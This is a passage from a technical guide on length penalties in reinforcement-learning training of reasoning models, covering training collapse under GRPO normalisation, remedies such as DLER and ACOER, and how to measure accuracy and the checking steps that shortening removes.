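| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
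| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a weight on wrong answers collapsed, even at β = 0.01, which is 30 times smaller than the bonus for right answers. One of the two runs with a weight only on right answers also collapsed.

The run that did not collapse still degraded more than its MATH-500 score suggests. By the last step, its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder set of 674 problems, had fallen from 55.3% to 33.2%.

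Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that penalising only correct answers is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it. Across all their experiments, they report collapse in 8 of 8 cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in 1 of 6 without one.

### Checking the explanation

Two effects explain the collapse. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a longer wrong answer gets a slightly lower advantage than a shorter one, and over thousands of updates this teaches the model to write less. In all-wrong groups, the rewards differ only by length, so normalisation turns a tiny penalty into a large update.

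Both parts assume that a wrong answer's reward is −βℓ, where ℓ is its length, so that long wrong answers lose the most. The formula printed for the experiments is different:

$$r_{\text{wrong}} = -\beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Here *L* is the 8,192-token limit. At β = 0.01, a wrong answer of 500 tokens loses 0.0094 and one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.0002. The penalty is largest for short wrong answers, so it should encourage the model to write more when it is wrong.

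The appendix does not resolve the conflict. Its table of exact formulas matches the table in the main text, but both contradict the proof, which assumes that the reward for a wrong answer falls as the answer gets longer. Either the formulas contain a sign error, or the experiments tested a reward that the explanation doesn't cover.

Lee and colleagues mark the onset of collapse at step 600 for β = 0.01, step 800 for β = 0.05 and step 1,000 for β = 0.10. This order fits the printed formula better, since a larger β would slow the shortening if the term encouraged longer wrong answers, but would bring the collapse forward if it punished length. With only one run at each setting, the order could also be due to chance.

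The wider count of 8 out of 8 has a similar problem, because only one of the printed formulas, a uniform penalty of 0.3ℓ/*L*, punishes long wrong answers as the derivation assumes. That penalty ended at 68.0% and 561 tokens. GRPO-LEAD, a published reward unrelated to *LEAD*, collapsed to 55.8% even though its formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. ReCut gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which favours longer wrong answers.

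A simpler possibility is that the bonus for short right answers caused most of the collapses. Every run in the table had that bonus, and its coefficient cancels in groups where every answer is right. The bonus would also explain why one of the correct-only runs collapsed. The five runs can't rule this out, because if one of them survived by luck, there was a 40% chance that it would be one of the two correct-only runs.

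Lee and colleagues also give a proof for groups of two. Suppose both answers are wrong and their rewards are −βℓ₁ and −βℓ₂. Each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, which is also the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap is. For example, wrong answers of 500 and 501 tokens produce the same advantages as wrong answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens.

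That part of the proof is correct, and it matters because it means a trivial difference in length can produce a full-sized update. As the lengths converge, the advantage stays at 1, because its numerator and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. The paper is wrong to claim that the advantage grows to infinity because the standard deviation shrinks to zero. In a group of 16, no normalised advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9, whatever the rewards are.

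All-wrong groups are also fairly rare. With 16 rollouts per group, a model that is right 20% of the time gets them all wrong in about 2.8% of groups, while one that is right 95% of the time gets them all right in about 44%. For a model that already scores close to 90%, most of the full-sized updates based on length alone probably come from right answers.

Penalizing length only in correct answers is still safer, because it gives groups where every answer is wrong an advantage of zero, but it doesn't remove the larger source of pressure.

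### Making the coefficient count again

The most direct remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette use the leave-one-out advantage from the previous section, which stays proportional to α when every answer is right. Raising α then shortened responses on MATH500, as intended. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 4,044 tokens before training and 3,340 after training with no penalty. With the penalty, it averaged 3,259 tokens at α = 0.05, 2,824 at 0.1, 1,978 at 0.2 and 1,719 at 0.4.

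*DLER* keeps a division but calculates the standard deviation over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues first subtract the mean reward of each group, then normalise:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}, \qquad A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(R)$$

In most batches, this standard deviation comes mainly from the differences between right and wrong answers. If it is 0.4, the shortest answer in the four-rollout example where every answer is right gets an advantage of 0.15 at α = 0.2 and 0.015 at α = 0.02. GRPO would give it 1.41 at both. The protection weakens if nearly every group in the batch has only right answers, because the standard deviation then comes mostly from differences in length.

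Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model with truncation at 4,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with group normalisation, but with batch normalisation it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 percentage points higher at a similar length.

Another option is to normalise correctness and length separately and then apply the coefficient. When every answer in a group is right, the correctness part is zero and the coefficient multiplies the length part, so the coefficient no longer cancels. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same NVIDIA group, compared this method with ordinary GRPO, using a reward that gave one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept improving with separate normalisation.

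Wei and colleagues also change the two weights during training. A reward gets more weight if it still varies between answers and has room to improve. A floor keeps the weight on correctness from falling too low.

Dropping the division can keep a model from learning behavior that earns only a small reward. *GDPO* also tested this change on a task where the model had to call software tools in a set format. The model learned to choose tools about as well as with standard GRPO, but it produced the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76% for GRPO. This is probably because, without the division, a small reward stays small even when nothing else separates the answers. A developer who removes the division should check that the model still learns the format.

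### Clipping and sampling in DLER

*DLER* combines batch normalisation with two other changes to training. One is to clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 1% to 1.2% before the update stops reinforcing it. *DLER* keeps the 20% limit on decreases and raises the limit on increases to 28%.

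Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but Liu and colleagues found that these included many words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often begin a check or a new approach. These words tend to have low probabilities and appear where the model is uncertain what to write next. If training keeps clipping increases in their probabilities, the model has more difficulty learning when to check its work or try another approach. Raising the clipping limit stopped the fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices of the next token are.

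The other change is dynamic sampling, which discards groups where every reward is 0 or every reward is 1 and draws new questions until the batch is full. With dynamic sampling, responses shortened quickly and then gradually grew again to use the 4,000 tokens allowed, whereas without it they settled at around 2,000.

Under truncation, the groups that dynamic sampling discards have zero advantages and only take up space in the batch. Dynamic sampling helps more when the penalty rises with length because, as Chang and colleagues explain, it removes the all-correct groups, where the penalty's coefficient cancels. The filter has to check correctness rather than total reward, because answers in an all-correct group have slightly different totals when their lengths differ.

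### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lee and colleagues propose a correct-only reward called ACOER, which adjusts itself in two ways. A right answer of length ℓ receives:

$$R = 1 + \alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1 + 5\,(1 - \ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of a moving average of the length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02 and stays between 0.01 and 0.50. After a warm-up of 200 steps, each adjustment raises it by 2%, or lowers it by 5% if average accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more over the last 100 steps.

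ACOER finished at 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens. This is weak evidence that the adjustments prevent collapse, because it comes from a single run and one of the two runs with a fixed correct-only penalty also did not collapse.

Anyone using ACOER needs to fix a gap in its formula, because the logarithm is undefined for answers at least 1.2 times as long as the budget. Since the budget is 85% of the average length, this affects any correct answer more than about 2% longer than average. An implementation could treat every length above the budget as equal to the budget, so that these answers get neither a bonus nor a penalty.

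Lowering $\alpha_t$ to control accuracy has no effect in groups where every answer is right, because ACOER uses GRPO's normalisation and $\alpha_t$ cancels. The moving budget also keeps pushing length down, because it stays 15% below the current average until it reaches 512 tokens. Both adjustments would probably work better with unnormalised or batch-normalised advantages. Su and Cardie's rule, which changes the penalty per token according to accuracy, has the same limitation in all-correct groups if a developer combines it with GRPO.

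### Choosing a starting value

A run with no length penalty shows how much shortening the rest of the training produces. When Lee and colleagues rewarded only correctness, their model's outputs were 26% shorter after 1,000 steps. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) suggests one reason: a model trained under a short output limit may come to prefer shorter answers whatever the reward. Without this control run, a developer may credit the penalty with shortening that would have happened anyway.

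The reward scale limits how large the coefficient can be. Chang and colleagues penalise only the text after the model's final answer first appears, which averaged about 1,400 tokens at the start. They kept the coefficient, β, below 0.0006 so that a typical right answer would still earn a positive reward, then tried 0.0002 and 0.0005. The smaller value gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller cut in length, so GRPO's reward normalisation had not cancelled the coefficient in every case.

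*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets the stricter condition that a correct answer of average length should not have a negative advantage. It tries several coefficients briefly at the start of training and measures how often each one meets this condition. This is a sensible test for any design, but a coefficient that passes early may fail later, when more groups consist almost entirely of correct answers.

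If lowering the weight of the length penalty has little effect, the design of the reward may be the problem. In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, and under GRPO the share of AIME answers over the 4,000-token limit changed by less than half a percentage point. Staying within the limit was so much easier than solving the problems that the model learned it first at all three weights. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, changing the weight had a more consistent effect.

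### What to watch and when to stop

In Lee and colleagues' runs, the earliest sign of collapse was how quickly responses shortened. At step 400, the correct-only run that later collapsed scored 87.8%, close to the surviving run's 88.6%. But its response length had already fallen to 2,778 tokens, while the surviving run was at 4,678 and did not get below 2,800 until after step 800. Arora and Zanette saw something similar at α = 0.4, where they think length fell too quickly for the model to adapt.

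A brief fall in accuracy is not enough reason to stop training. In the *GDPO* experiments, accuracy dropped during the first 100 steps while the model learned to stay within the length limit, then recovered. In a collapse, accuracy keeps falling after length has already dropped sharply, and further training does not restore it.

Average length can hide other problems. In the *GDPO* run with ordinary GRPO, almost every response was still within the length limit when accuracy began to fall, but the longest response in each batch had started to grow sharply. Plotting entropy also helps, because a steady fall suggests the model is settling on a narrow set of responses.

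Lee and colleagues recommend tracking the share of groups in which every reward is identical. In their stable runs, this share stayed below 0.35. In the runs that collapsed, it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. The threshold may not carry over to other rewards. Truncation can produce many groups with only zero rewards from the start, as it did in *DLER*. With a penalty that rises with length, a group of correct answers has identical rewards only if the answers are all the same length. Counting all-correct and all-incorrect groups separately is more informative.

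Accuracy checks need to be frequent. Lee and colleagues tested every 200 steps, and their run with β = 0.01 lost almost 12 percentage points of accuracy between two tests. Arora and Zanette tested every 10 steps, as did Liu and colleagues in *DLER*. The checks should include a harder set of problems, since the surviving correct-only run lost far more accuracy on OlympiadBench than on MATH-500.

On 500 questions, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a 2-point drop may be due to chance. A reasonable rule is to pause the run when two checks in a row are at least 3 points below the best score and length is still falling. The formal definition of collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* would trigger a pause too late, because it requires accuracy to stay at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps.

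If accuracy falls during training, the developer can return to a copy of the model saved before the fall and either keep it or continue training with a weaker penalty. Lee and colleagues' ReCut run ended at 65.6% on MATH-500, but at step 400 it had scored 87.6% with 2,487 tokens, 55% fewer than the original model used.

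## Checking what happens to accuracy

A length-accuracy curve shows how accuracy changes as a penalty shortens reasoning traces. The horizontal axis gives the average number of tokens per response, and the vertical axis gives the share of correct answers. Each point is a separate model, usually trained with a different penalty strength. Good models sit high and to the left. Collapsed runs don't belong on the curve, because their position depends mostly on when training stopped.

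*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided DeepSeek-R1's responses to MATH-500 problems into ten groups, from shortest to longest. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and was 44.4% in the longest. A model tends to write more when a problem is hard for it, so these results don't show that shorter responses would have been right more often. To find out how a penalty affects accuracy, a developer has to train a model with it and test the new model on the same problems as the original.

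### Easy problems can lose as much as hard ones

Besides MATH500, Arora and Zanette tested their 7-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024 and on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per response.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% / 1,626 | 93.3% / 4,044 | 55.7% / 13,173 |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 93.6% / 1,346 | 92.7% / 3,340 | 53.7% / 11,725 |
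| α = 0.05 | 92.7% / 943 | 92.3% / 3,259 | 56.0% / 10,768 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7% / 813 | 92.1% / 2,824 | 51.3% / 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9% / 249 | 88.3% / 1,978 | 53.3% / 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3% / 106 | 83.3% / 1,719 | 51.3% / 9,832 |

Compared with the original model, the one trained at α = 0.4 wrote 93% less on GSM8K, 57% less on MATH500 and 25% less on AIME. Its accuracy fell by 10.3, 10.0 and 4.4 percentage points, respectively. GSM8K, the easiest set, had the largest cut in length and lost as much accuracy as any, so easy problems were not a safer place to save tokens here. Responses on GSM8K averaged 106 tokens, which is only a few sentences, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled.

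At α = 0.1, the model wrote 30% less on MATH500, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. Raising α further reduced accuracy more for each token removed. For every 100 tokens removed, accuracy fell by about 0.4 points between α = 0.1 and 0.2, and by about 1.9 points between 0.2 and 0.4.

An average over the three sets hides most of this. The original model averages 80.5% accuracy and 6,281 tokens, while the α = 0.4 model averages 72.3% and 3,886 tokens, which is 38% fewer. AIME supplies about 70% of the original model's tokens in that average, so the 93% cut on GSM8K barely affects it. A homework service that mostly receives school problems would save a very different share of its tokens than a service for competition mathematicians.

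The control run with no penalty matters for accuracy as well as length. On MATH500, that run alone produced more than half of the token savings seen at α = 0.1, and half of the accuracy loss. For Arora and Zanette's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. On GSM8K, training without a penalty gave 85.8% accuracy with 1,283 tokens, while training at α = 0.1 gave 83.2% with 688, so the penalty nearly halved the length and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Compared only with the original model, which scored 76.3% with 676 tokens, the penalty would seem to have raised accuracy with little change in length.

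A penalty should also do better than stopping the original model early. Arora and Zanette cut off the original 7-billion-parameter model at 8,000 tokens and counted unfinished responses as wrong. Its responses on MATH500 averaged 3,321 tokens, and it scored 88.6%. The model trained at α = 0.05 gave slightly shorter responses on average and scored 92.3%, so training had done more than teach it when to stop.

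### How much of an AIME result is chance

The AIME scores in the table don't fall steadily as the penalty gets stronger. The α = 0.05 model scores higher than the original, and the α = 0.1 and α = 0.4 models tie. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Arora and Zanette sampled ten responses to each, so the 4.4-point loss at α = 0.4 amounts to 13 responses out of 300. If a model went from always solving one problem to never solving it, that alone would lower its score by 3.3 points.

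Scores from one response per problem are even less reliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Small competition sets were the most affected. Sampling more responses reduces this noise. With 32 responses per problem, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024.

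But extra responses don't add problems, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. Even a perfectly measured score on 30 problems may not hold for the next 30. A developer can estimate this uncertainty by comparing the two models problem by problem:

1. For each problem, subtract the original model's success rate from the new model's.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of these differences, $s_d$.
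3. Divide it by the square root of the number of problems, $n$, to get the standard error of the change in accuracy:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $s_d$ were 25 points, the standard error would be 4.6 points with 30 problems and 1.1 points with 500. The 4.4-point loss on AIME could then easily be chance, but the 10-point loss on MATH500 could not.

Results also vary between training runs. In the first version of their paper, Arora and Zanette reported that the 7-billion-parameter model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME with slightly higher accuracy. In a revised version, which combines results from three random seeds, the saving is still 16%, but accuracy falls by 3.3 points.

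AIME 2024 has another weakness as a test of length penalties. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), its problems are partly present in training data, and some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. A model that remembers an answer needs little reasoning, so these problems can make a penalty look safer than it is. The same review warns that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, which many studies of length penalties use, including Arora and Zanette's.

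### When a longer trace lowers accuracy

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with different length controls. Within each comparison, they kept the training problems, the 16,000-token limit and the number of training steps the same. For the smallest model, they tried Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, ALP and DRPO at several strengths, and two methods without a penalty. For the other two, they compared ALP with one unpenalised method.

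In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, reached a peak, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best ALP version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The smallest model showed the same pattern on all four mathematics sets and on code generation.

Nohara and colleagues used the smallest model to rule out two simple explanations. The first was that models with short traces did badly because they had processed fewer tokens in training. The pattern remained when every method got the same computing time, which gave the short-trace models more training steps. The second was that long responses failed because they hit the 32,000-token limit during testing, but raising the limit to 64,000 made little difference.

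On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with response length and did not peak within the range tested. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.3% to 21.5%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 27.4% to 35.6%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems are harder, so the best length may be beyond that range. Qwen3-4B-Base may also have seen some of the AIME 2024 problems before, which would make short traces look better on that test. Either way, the best length for one set of problems can be too short for another.

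### The most common answer and the single answer

Longer reasoning can improve a model's most common answer while making any single answer less reliable. To measure this, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and grouped them by final answer. The largest group is called the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is right. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that give some other answer:

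$$\text{Mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - p_q^{\text{mode}}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the set of problems, and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of responses to problem *q* that give the most common answer.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. Seven of ten responses give 12, and the other three give 10, 14 and 15. Ordinary accuracy is 70%. The most common answer is right, so the problem counts as solved for mode accuracy, and mode leakage is 0.3.

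Now suppose two versions of a model each answer two problems ten times:

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A (right answer 12) | 12 ten times | 12 seven times, three different wrong answers |
| Problem B (right answer 30) | 28 six times, 30 three times, 25 once | 30 five times, 28 twice, three other wrong answers |
| Ordinary accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
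| Mode leakage | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On problem B, the short-trace model usually makes one particular mistake. With longer reasoning it often avoids that mistake, and the correct answer, 30, becomes the most common. On problem A, the short-trace model is already right every time, so longer reasoning can only lower its accuracy. Overall, a single long response is slightly less likely to be right than a short one, but with longer reasoning the most common answer is right on both problems.

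Nohara and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons. Mode accuracy kept rising at lengths where ordinary accuracy had stopped improving, and mode leakage rose with it. In several comparisons, leakage was also high for the shortest traces, but this was because the model had not settled on any answer, and its most common answer was often wrong.

These measurements don't explain why the answers spread out. A longer trace gives a model more chances to catch a mistake or abandon a right answer, which would produce this spread. Confirming that this is the cause would require reading the traces.

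The best length therefore depends on how people will use the model. If a service generates one response per question, an intermediate length may be best. If it generates ten and returns the most common answer, longer traces may be worth having, although generating ten responses takes more compute. A developer who checks only ordinary accuracy could also miss that a penalty has made the model repeat the same wrong answer, which makes the mistake harder to catch by asking again.

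### Large cuts without a loss in accuracy

Liu and colleagues used *DLER* to train the same 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette started from, with truncation at 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose slightly on all five test sets:

| Test set | Original | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% / 3,999 | 94.2% / 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% / 13,241 | 55.6% / 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% / 7,461 | 84.4% / 2,512 |
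| Minerva | 49.8% / 5,199 | 53.9% / 2,058 |
| Olympiad Bench | 58.2% / 8,837 | 60.5% / 2,592 |

Average length fell by 69% for the larger model and by 77% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Further training with a 2,000-token limit on questions that the models already answered reliably increased the reductions to 73% and 80%. Accuracy stayed about the same, except that the larger model lost 1.7 points on AIME.

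The size of a cut in response length does not determine how much accuracy a model loses. On MATH500, Arora and Zanette's α = 0.4 model scored about 11 points below the *DLER* model at a similar length. The two-sided reward in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* cut length by 60% and lowered AIME accuracy by more than 25 points, while *DLER* cut AIME responses by 76% without losing accuracy.

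The amount of training may explain part of the difference. *DLER* ran for 450 steps with 512 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 3.7 million rollouts. Arora and Zanette used about 26,000. More training gives a model more opportunity to learn to solve problems in fewer tokens. It might also have raised accuracy without any penalty, and Liu and colleagues' main comparison does not include an unpenalised model trained in the same way. A penalised model could therefore match the original model's score even if the penalty itself reduced accuracy.

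Liu and colleagues also replaced truncation with other penalties, including a cosine reward, Aggarwal and Welleck's maximum budget and a published reward called Laser. The resulting models lay along one frontier, so none gave responses that were both shorter and more accurate than another's. Changing the penalty moved a model along this frontier. The frontier shifted when the training recipe changed, and a model trained with Laser under the *DLER* recipe was more accurate than the published Laser models at a similar or shorter length.

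This fits Nohara and colleagues' finding that three different methods produced curves of the same general shape. A model beyond the peak of such a curve is not on the frontier, because a model with shorter responses is more accurate. Both studies compared methods that score a whole response by its length, so their results may not apply to step-level penalties such as SWAP.

*DLER* did not preserve accuracy on every model. Nemotron-8B, a stronger model, gave responses about 55% shorter, but its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training problems that are too easy for such a model. They recovered the loss by taking only the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaling them to 70%, and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its responses were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

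### Solving a problem at least once

Average accuracy can also hide a loss of variety in a model's solutions. Pass@k can reveal this loss. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of *k* independent responses is right. It is most useful when a program can pick out the right response, for example by running code against a set of tests.

On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model in the *DLER* experiments had a pass@16 of 83.3%. *DLER* training lowered it to 75.2%, even though the accuracy of a single response did not fall. The trained model needed 256 responses per problem to reach 83.3%.

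Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement because generating those 256 responses in parallel took 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original model's 16. But the short responses used more tokens in total. At the average lengths in the table, 256 short responses come to about 827,000 tokens and 16 long ones to about 212,000. The result was better for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the version with shorter responses reached 80% with twice as many responses but less than half as many tokens.

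The length penalty may not have caused the lower pass@k. Training that makes single answers more accurate often reduces pass@k even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Only a comparison with an unpenalised run using the same recipe could separate the two effects.

### What these benchmarks leave untested

Nearly all of these results come from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The revised version of Arora and Zanette's paper adds common-sense questions and logic puzzles. Results on other kinds of task are mixed.

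*ExpThink* (2026) reports that models trained to reason more briefly on mathematics also did better on science and general knowledge. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 16.0% to 25.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The gain could therefore mean only that more responses reached an answer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.2%, well above that, which is better evidence that shorter reasoning can work outside mathematics.

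A penalty can also change a model's strategy on tasks unlike those in training. Luc Feron and a co-author found such a change in *side effects of length penalty in rl*. Accuracy on a spelling check fell from 94% to 84%, while AIME 2025 scores held up.

Mathematics scores also don't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of shortening traces, including Aggarwal and Welleck's L1. The table compares Qwen3-8B with its exact-budget L1 version.

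| Test | Original | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to 400 harmful requests | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| Multilingual questions | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Recognising that a text does not contain the answer | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Average of the three | 70.2% | 68.7% |

The average score falls by only 1.5 points, even though the safety score falls by 10. The ability that declines most also varies between models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 left the safety score almost unchanged, but the model's score for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

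Length training may not have caused all of the safety loss. Adding "Be concise." to the prompt, with no training, lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score to 63.0%. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, and Zeng and colleagues compared each shortened model with its original rather than with a version trained without a length reward. A developer who already has an unpenalised control run can give it the same safety tests to see how much of the loss occurs without the length penalty.

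## Finding out whether checking or needed work was cut

A developer has to compare the responses to find out what a length penalty removed, because accuracy alone doesn't show it. If accuracy holds after a large cut, the missing text may have been repetition, or it may have included checks that the test problems didn't need. If accuracy falls, the model may have skipped a calculation, missed a mistake, or chosen a cruder method before it wrote any working.

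### Sorting the missing text

The comparison works best with three models: the original, the penalised one, and a control that had the same training without the penalty. Each should answer the same problems several times. The developer can then sort the text as follows:

1. Split every response into steps, including the written answer after the trace. A step can be a line, or a block of fixed size. Li and colleagues, whose SWAP method penalises single steps, use blocks of about 350 tokens that end at a line break.
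2. Mark the first place where the response gives a candidate answer, right or wrong.
3. Label each later step as a repeat, a check, a new approach or a correction.
4. Note every change of answer, and whether it went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.
5. Compare the models problem by problem, using rates per 1,000 tokens as well as totals.
6. Delete one kind of step from the original model's traces and let that model finish from there several times. If it now gets fewer right answers, it was using the deleted text.
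7. Run the models on tasks where a skipped step causes an error that is easy to see.

Marking the changes of answer can reveal a loss that the final score hides. Suppose two models each answer 100 problems:

| | Original | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 88 | 90 |
| Wrong answers later corrected | 4 | 1 |
| Right answers later spoiled | 1 | 0 |
| Final answer right | 91 | 91 |

Both models score 91%. The penalised model makes one correction where the original made four, but its first answers are right more often, which makes up for the difference. On harder problems, where first answers are wrong more often, the missing corrections could lower the score.

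Finding the first answer is harder than it sounds, since a search for "12" also finds every other 12 in the working. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to find the sentence that first reaches the correct answer. Their method, DEPO, treats everything in the trace after that sentence as inefficient. It counts the phrases there that open an alternative solution and the words that signal self-reflection, and takes the larger count, *K*, as the number of redundant steps. It then multiplies the advantage of that text by:

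$$f = 1 - \beta\,(1 - e^{-\beta K})$$

With their β of 0.5, four redundant steps reduce the multiplier to about 0.57, and it never falls below 0.5.

Splitting the reasoning at the first correct answer requires an answer key, which the model doesn't have when someone uses it. A model that learns to stop after a correct first answer may also stop after a wrong one. To find out whether checking or needed work was cut, it is therefore better to split at the first candidate answer, whether or not it is right.

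The comparison should include the written answer as well as the trace, because work can move from the trace to the answer. In an example from Arora and Zanette, a traveller converts half of $300 into pounds and half into euros, and the question is how many more euros than pounds she will have. The model trained at α = 0.2 does the conversions in the trace and repeats them in the answer. At α = 0.4, where the penalty is stronger, the trace lists the steps without numbers and only the answer contains the calculation, but the result is 22 in both cases. The stronger penalty removed one of two copies of the calculation, though comparing only the traces would suggest that it removed the calculation entirely.

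*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores a trace's redundancy partly by the share of its steps labeled "review". A review that catches a mistake raises that score as much as one that repeats a correct sum, so we can't tell from the share of reviews how many were useful.

Deleting text is a more direct test, although it leaves a trace that the model might never have written. A fair comparison requires deleting the same amount of other text from the same traces. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a related test on a model whose visible reasoning had almost disappeared under a length penalty. The test involved intervening on the leftover token to see whether it carried meaning or only marked the move to the answer.

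Together, these measurements suggest what the penalty removed:

| What the developer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer repeats, and as many corrections per wrong first answer | The penalty removed repetition |
| Fewer corrections per wrong first answer | The penalty removed useful checking |
| Fewer steps before the first answer, and worse first answers | The penalty removed needed work |
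| Fewer steps before the first answer, and equally good first answers | The model didn't need the steps, or does them without writing them down |

### Why totals mislead

In the revised version of their paper, Arora and Zanette count how often the 7-billion-parameter model backtracks and verifies on MATH500. They identify both by keywords, such as "wait" and "actually" for backtracking, and "check" and "verify" for verification. Dividing the counts by the average response length gives a rough rate per 1,000 tokens. The lengths come from the revised paper, so they differ slightly from those in the previous section.

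| Model | Average tokens | Backtracks per response | Backtracks per 1,000 tokens | Verifications per response | Verifications per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,086 | 19.14 | 4.7 | 4.60 | 1.1 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,976 | 8.89 | 3.0 | 3.29 | 1.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 2,568 | 9.91 | 3.9 | 3.06 | 1.2 |
| α = 0.2 | 2,121 | 5.56 | 2.6 | 1.53 | 0.7 |
| α = 0.4 | 1,678 | 6.39 | 3.8 | 1.18 | 0.7 |

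Backtracks fall by two thirds, from 19.14 per response in the original model to 6.39 at α = 0.4. But the responses are also 59% shorter, at 1,678 tokens. At the original model's rate of backtracking per token, a response of that length would contain about 7.9 backtracks, so the shorter length accounts for almost 90% of the fall.

The rate of verification changed more than the rate of backtracking. It stayed about the same up to α = 0.1, then dropped by more than a third at α = 0.2. To someone looking only at the totals, backtracking would seem to have changed more at α = 0.05, because the number of backtracks had already halved while the number of verifications had fallen by only 28%.

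Training without a penalty also shortened responses, to 3,416 tokens, but the table has no row for it, so some of the change in both behaviours may come from the training itself. A few runaway traces that repeat "wait" dozens of times could also heavily affect the averages, so it is worth reporting the median as well.

Luc Feron and a co-author measured the rate of backtracking directly, as how often per token the model writes "wait". They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward and found that the rate fell as training went on. They explained the fall by comparing correct responses to the same problem. The longest usually had a higher rate than the shortest, so a reward for brevity favours responses with less backtracking per token.

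Among short responses, however, the rate was higher in the penalised model than in the original or the unpenalised control. Both findings can be true because an overall rate depends on the mix of short and long responses. Here is an invented example with ten responses from each model:

| | Original | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Short responses (500 tokens) | 5, with 1 backtrack each | 9, with 2 backtracks each |
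| Long responses (4,000 tokens) | 5, with 24 backtracks each | 1, with 24 backtracks |
| Rate in short responses, per 1,000 tokens | 2 | 4 |
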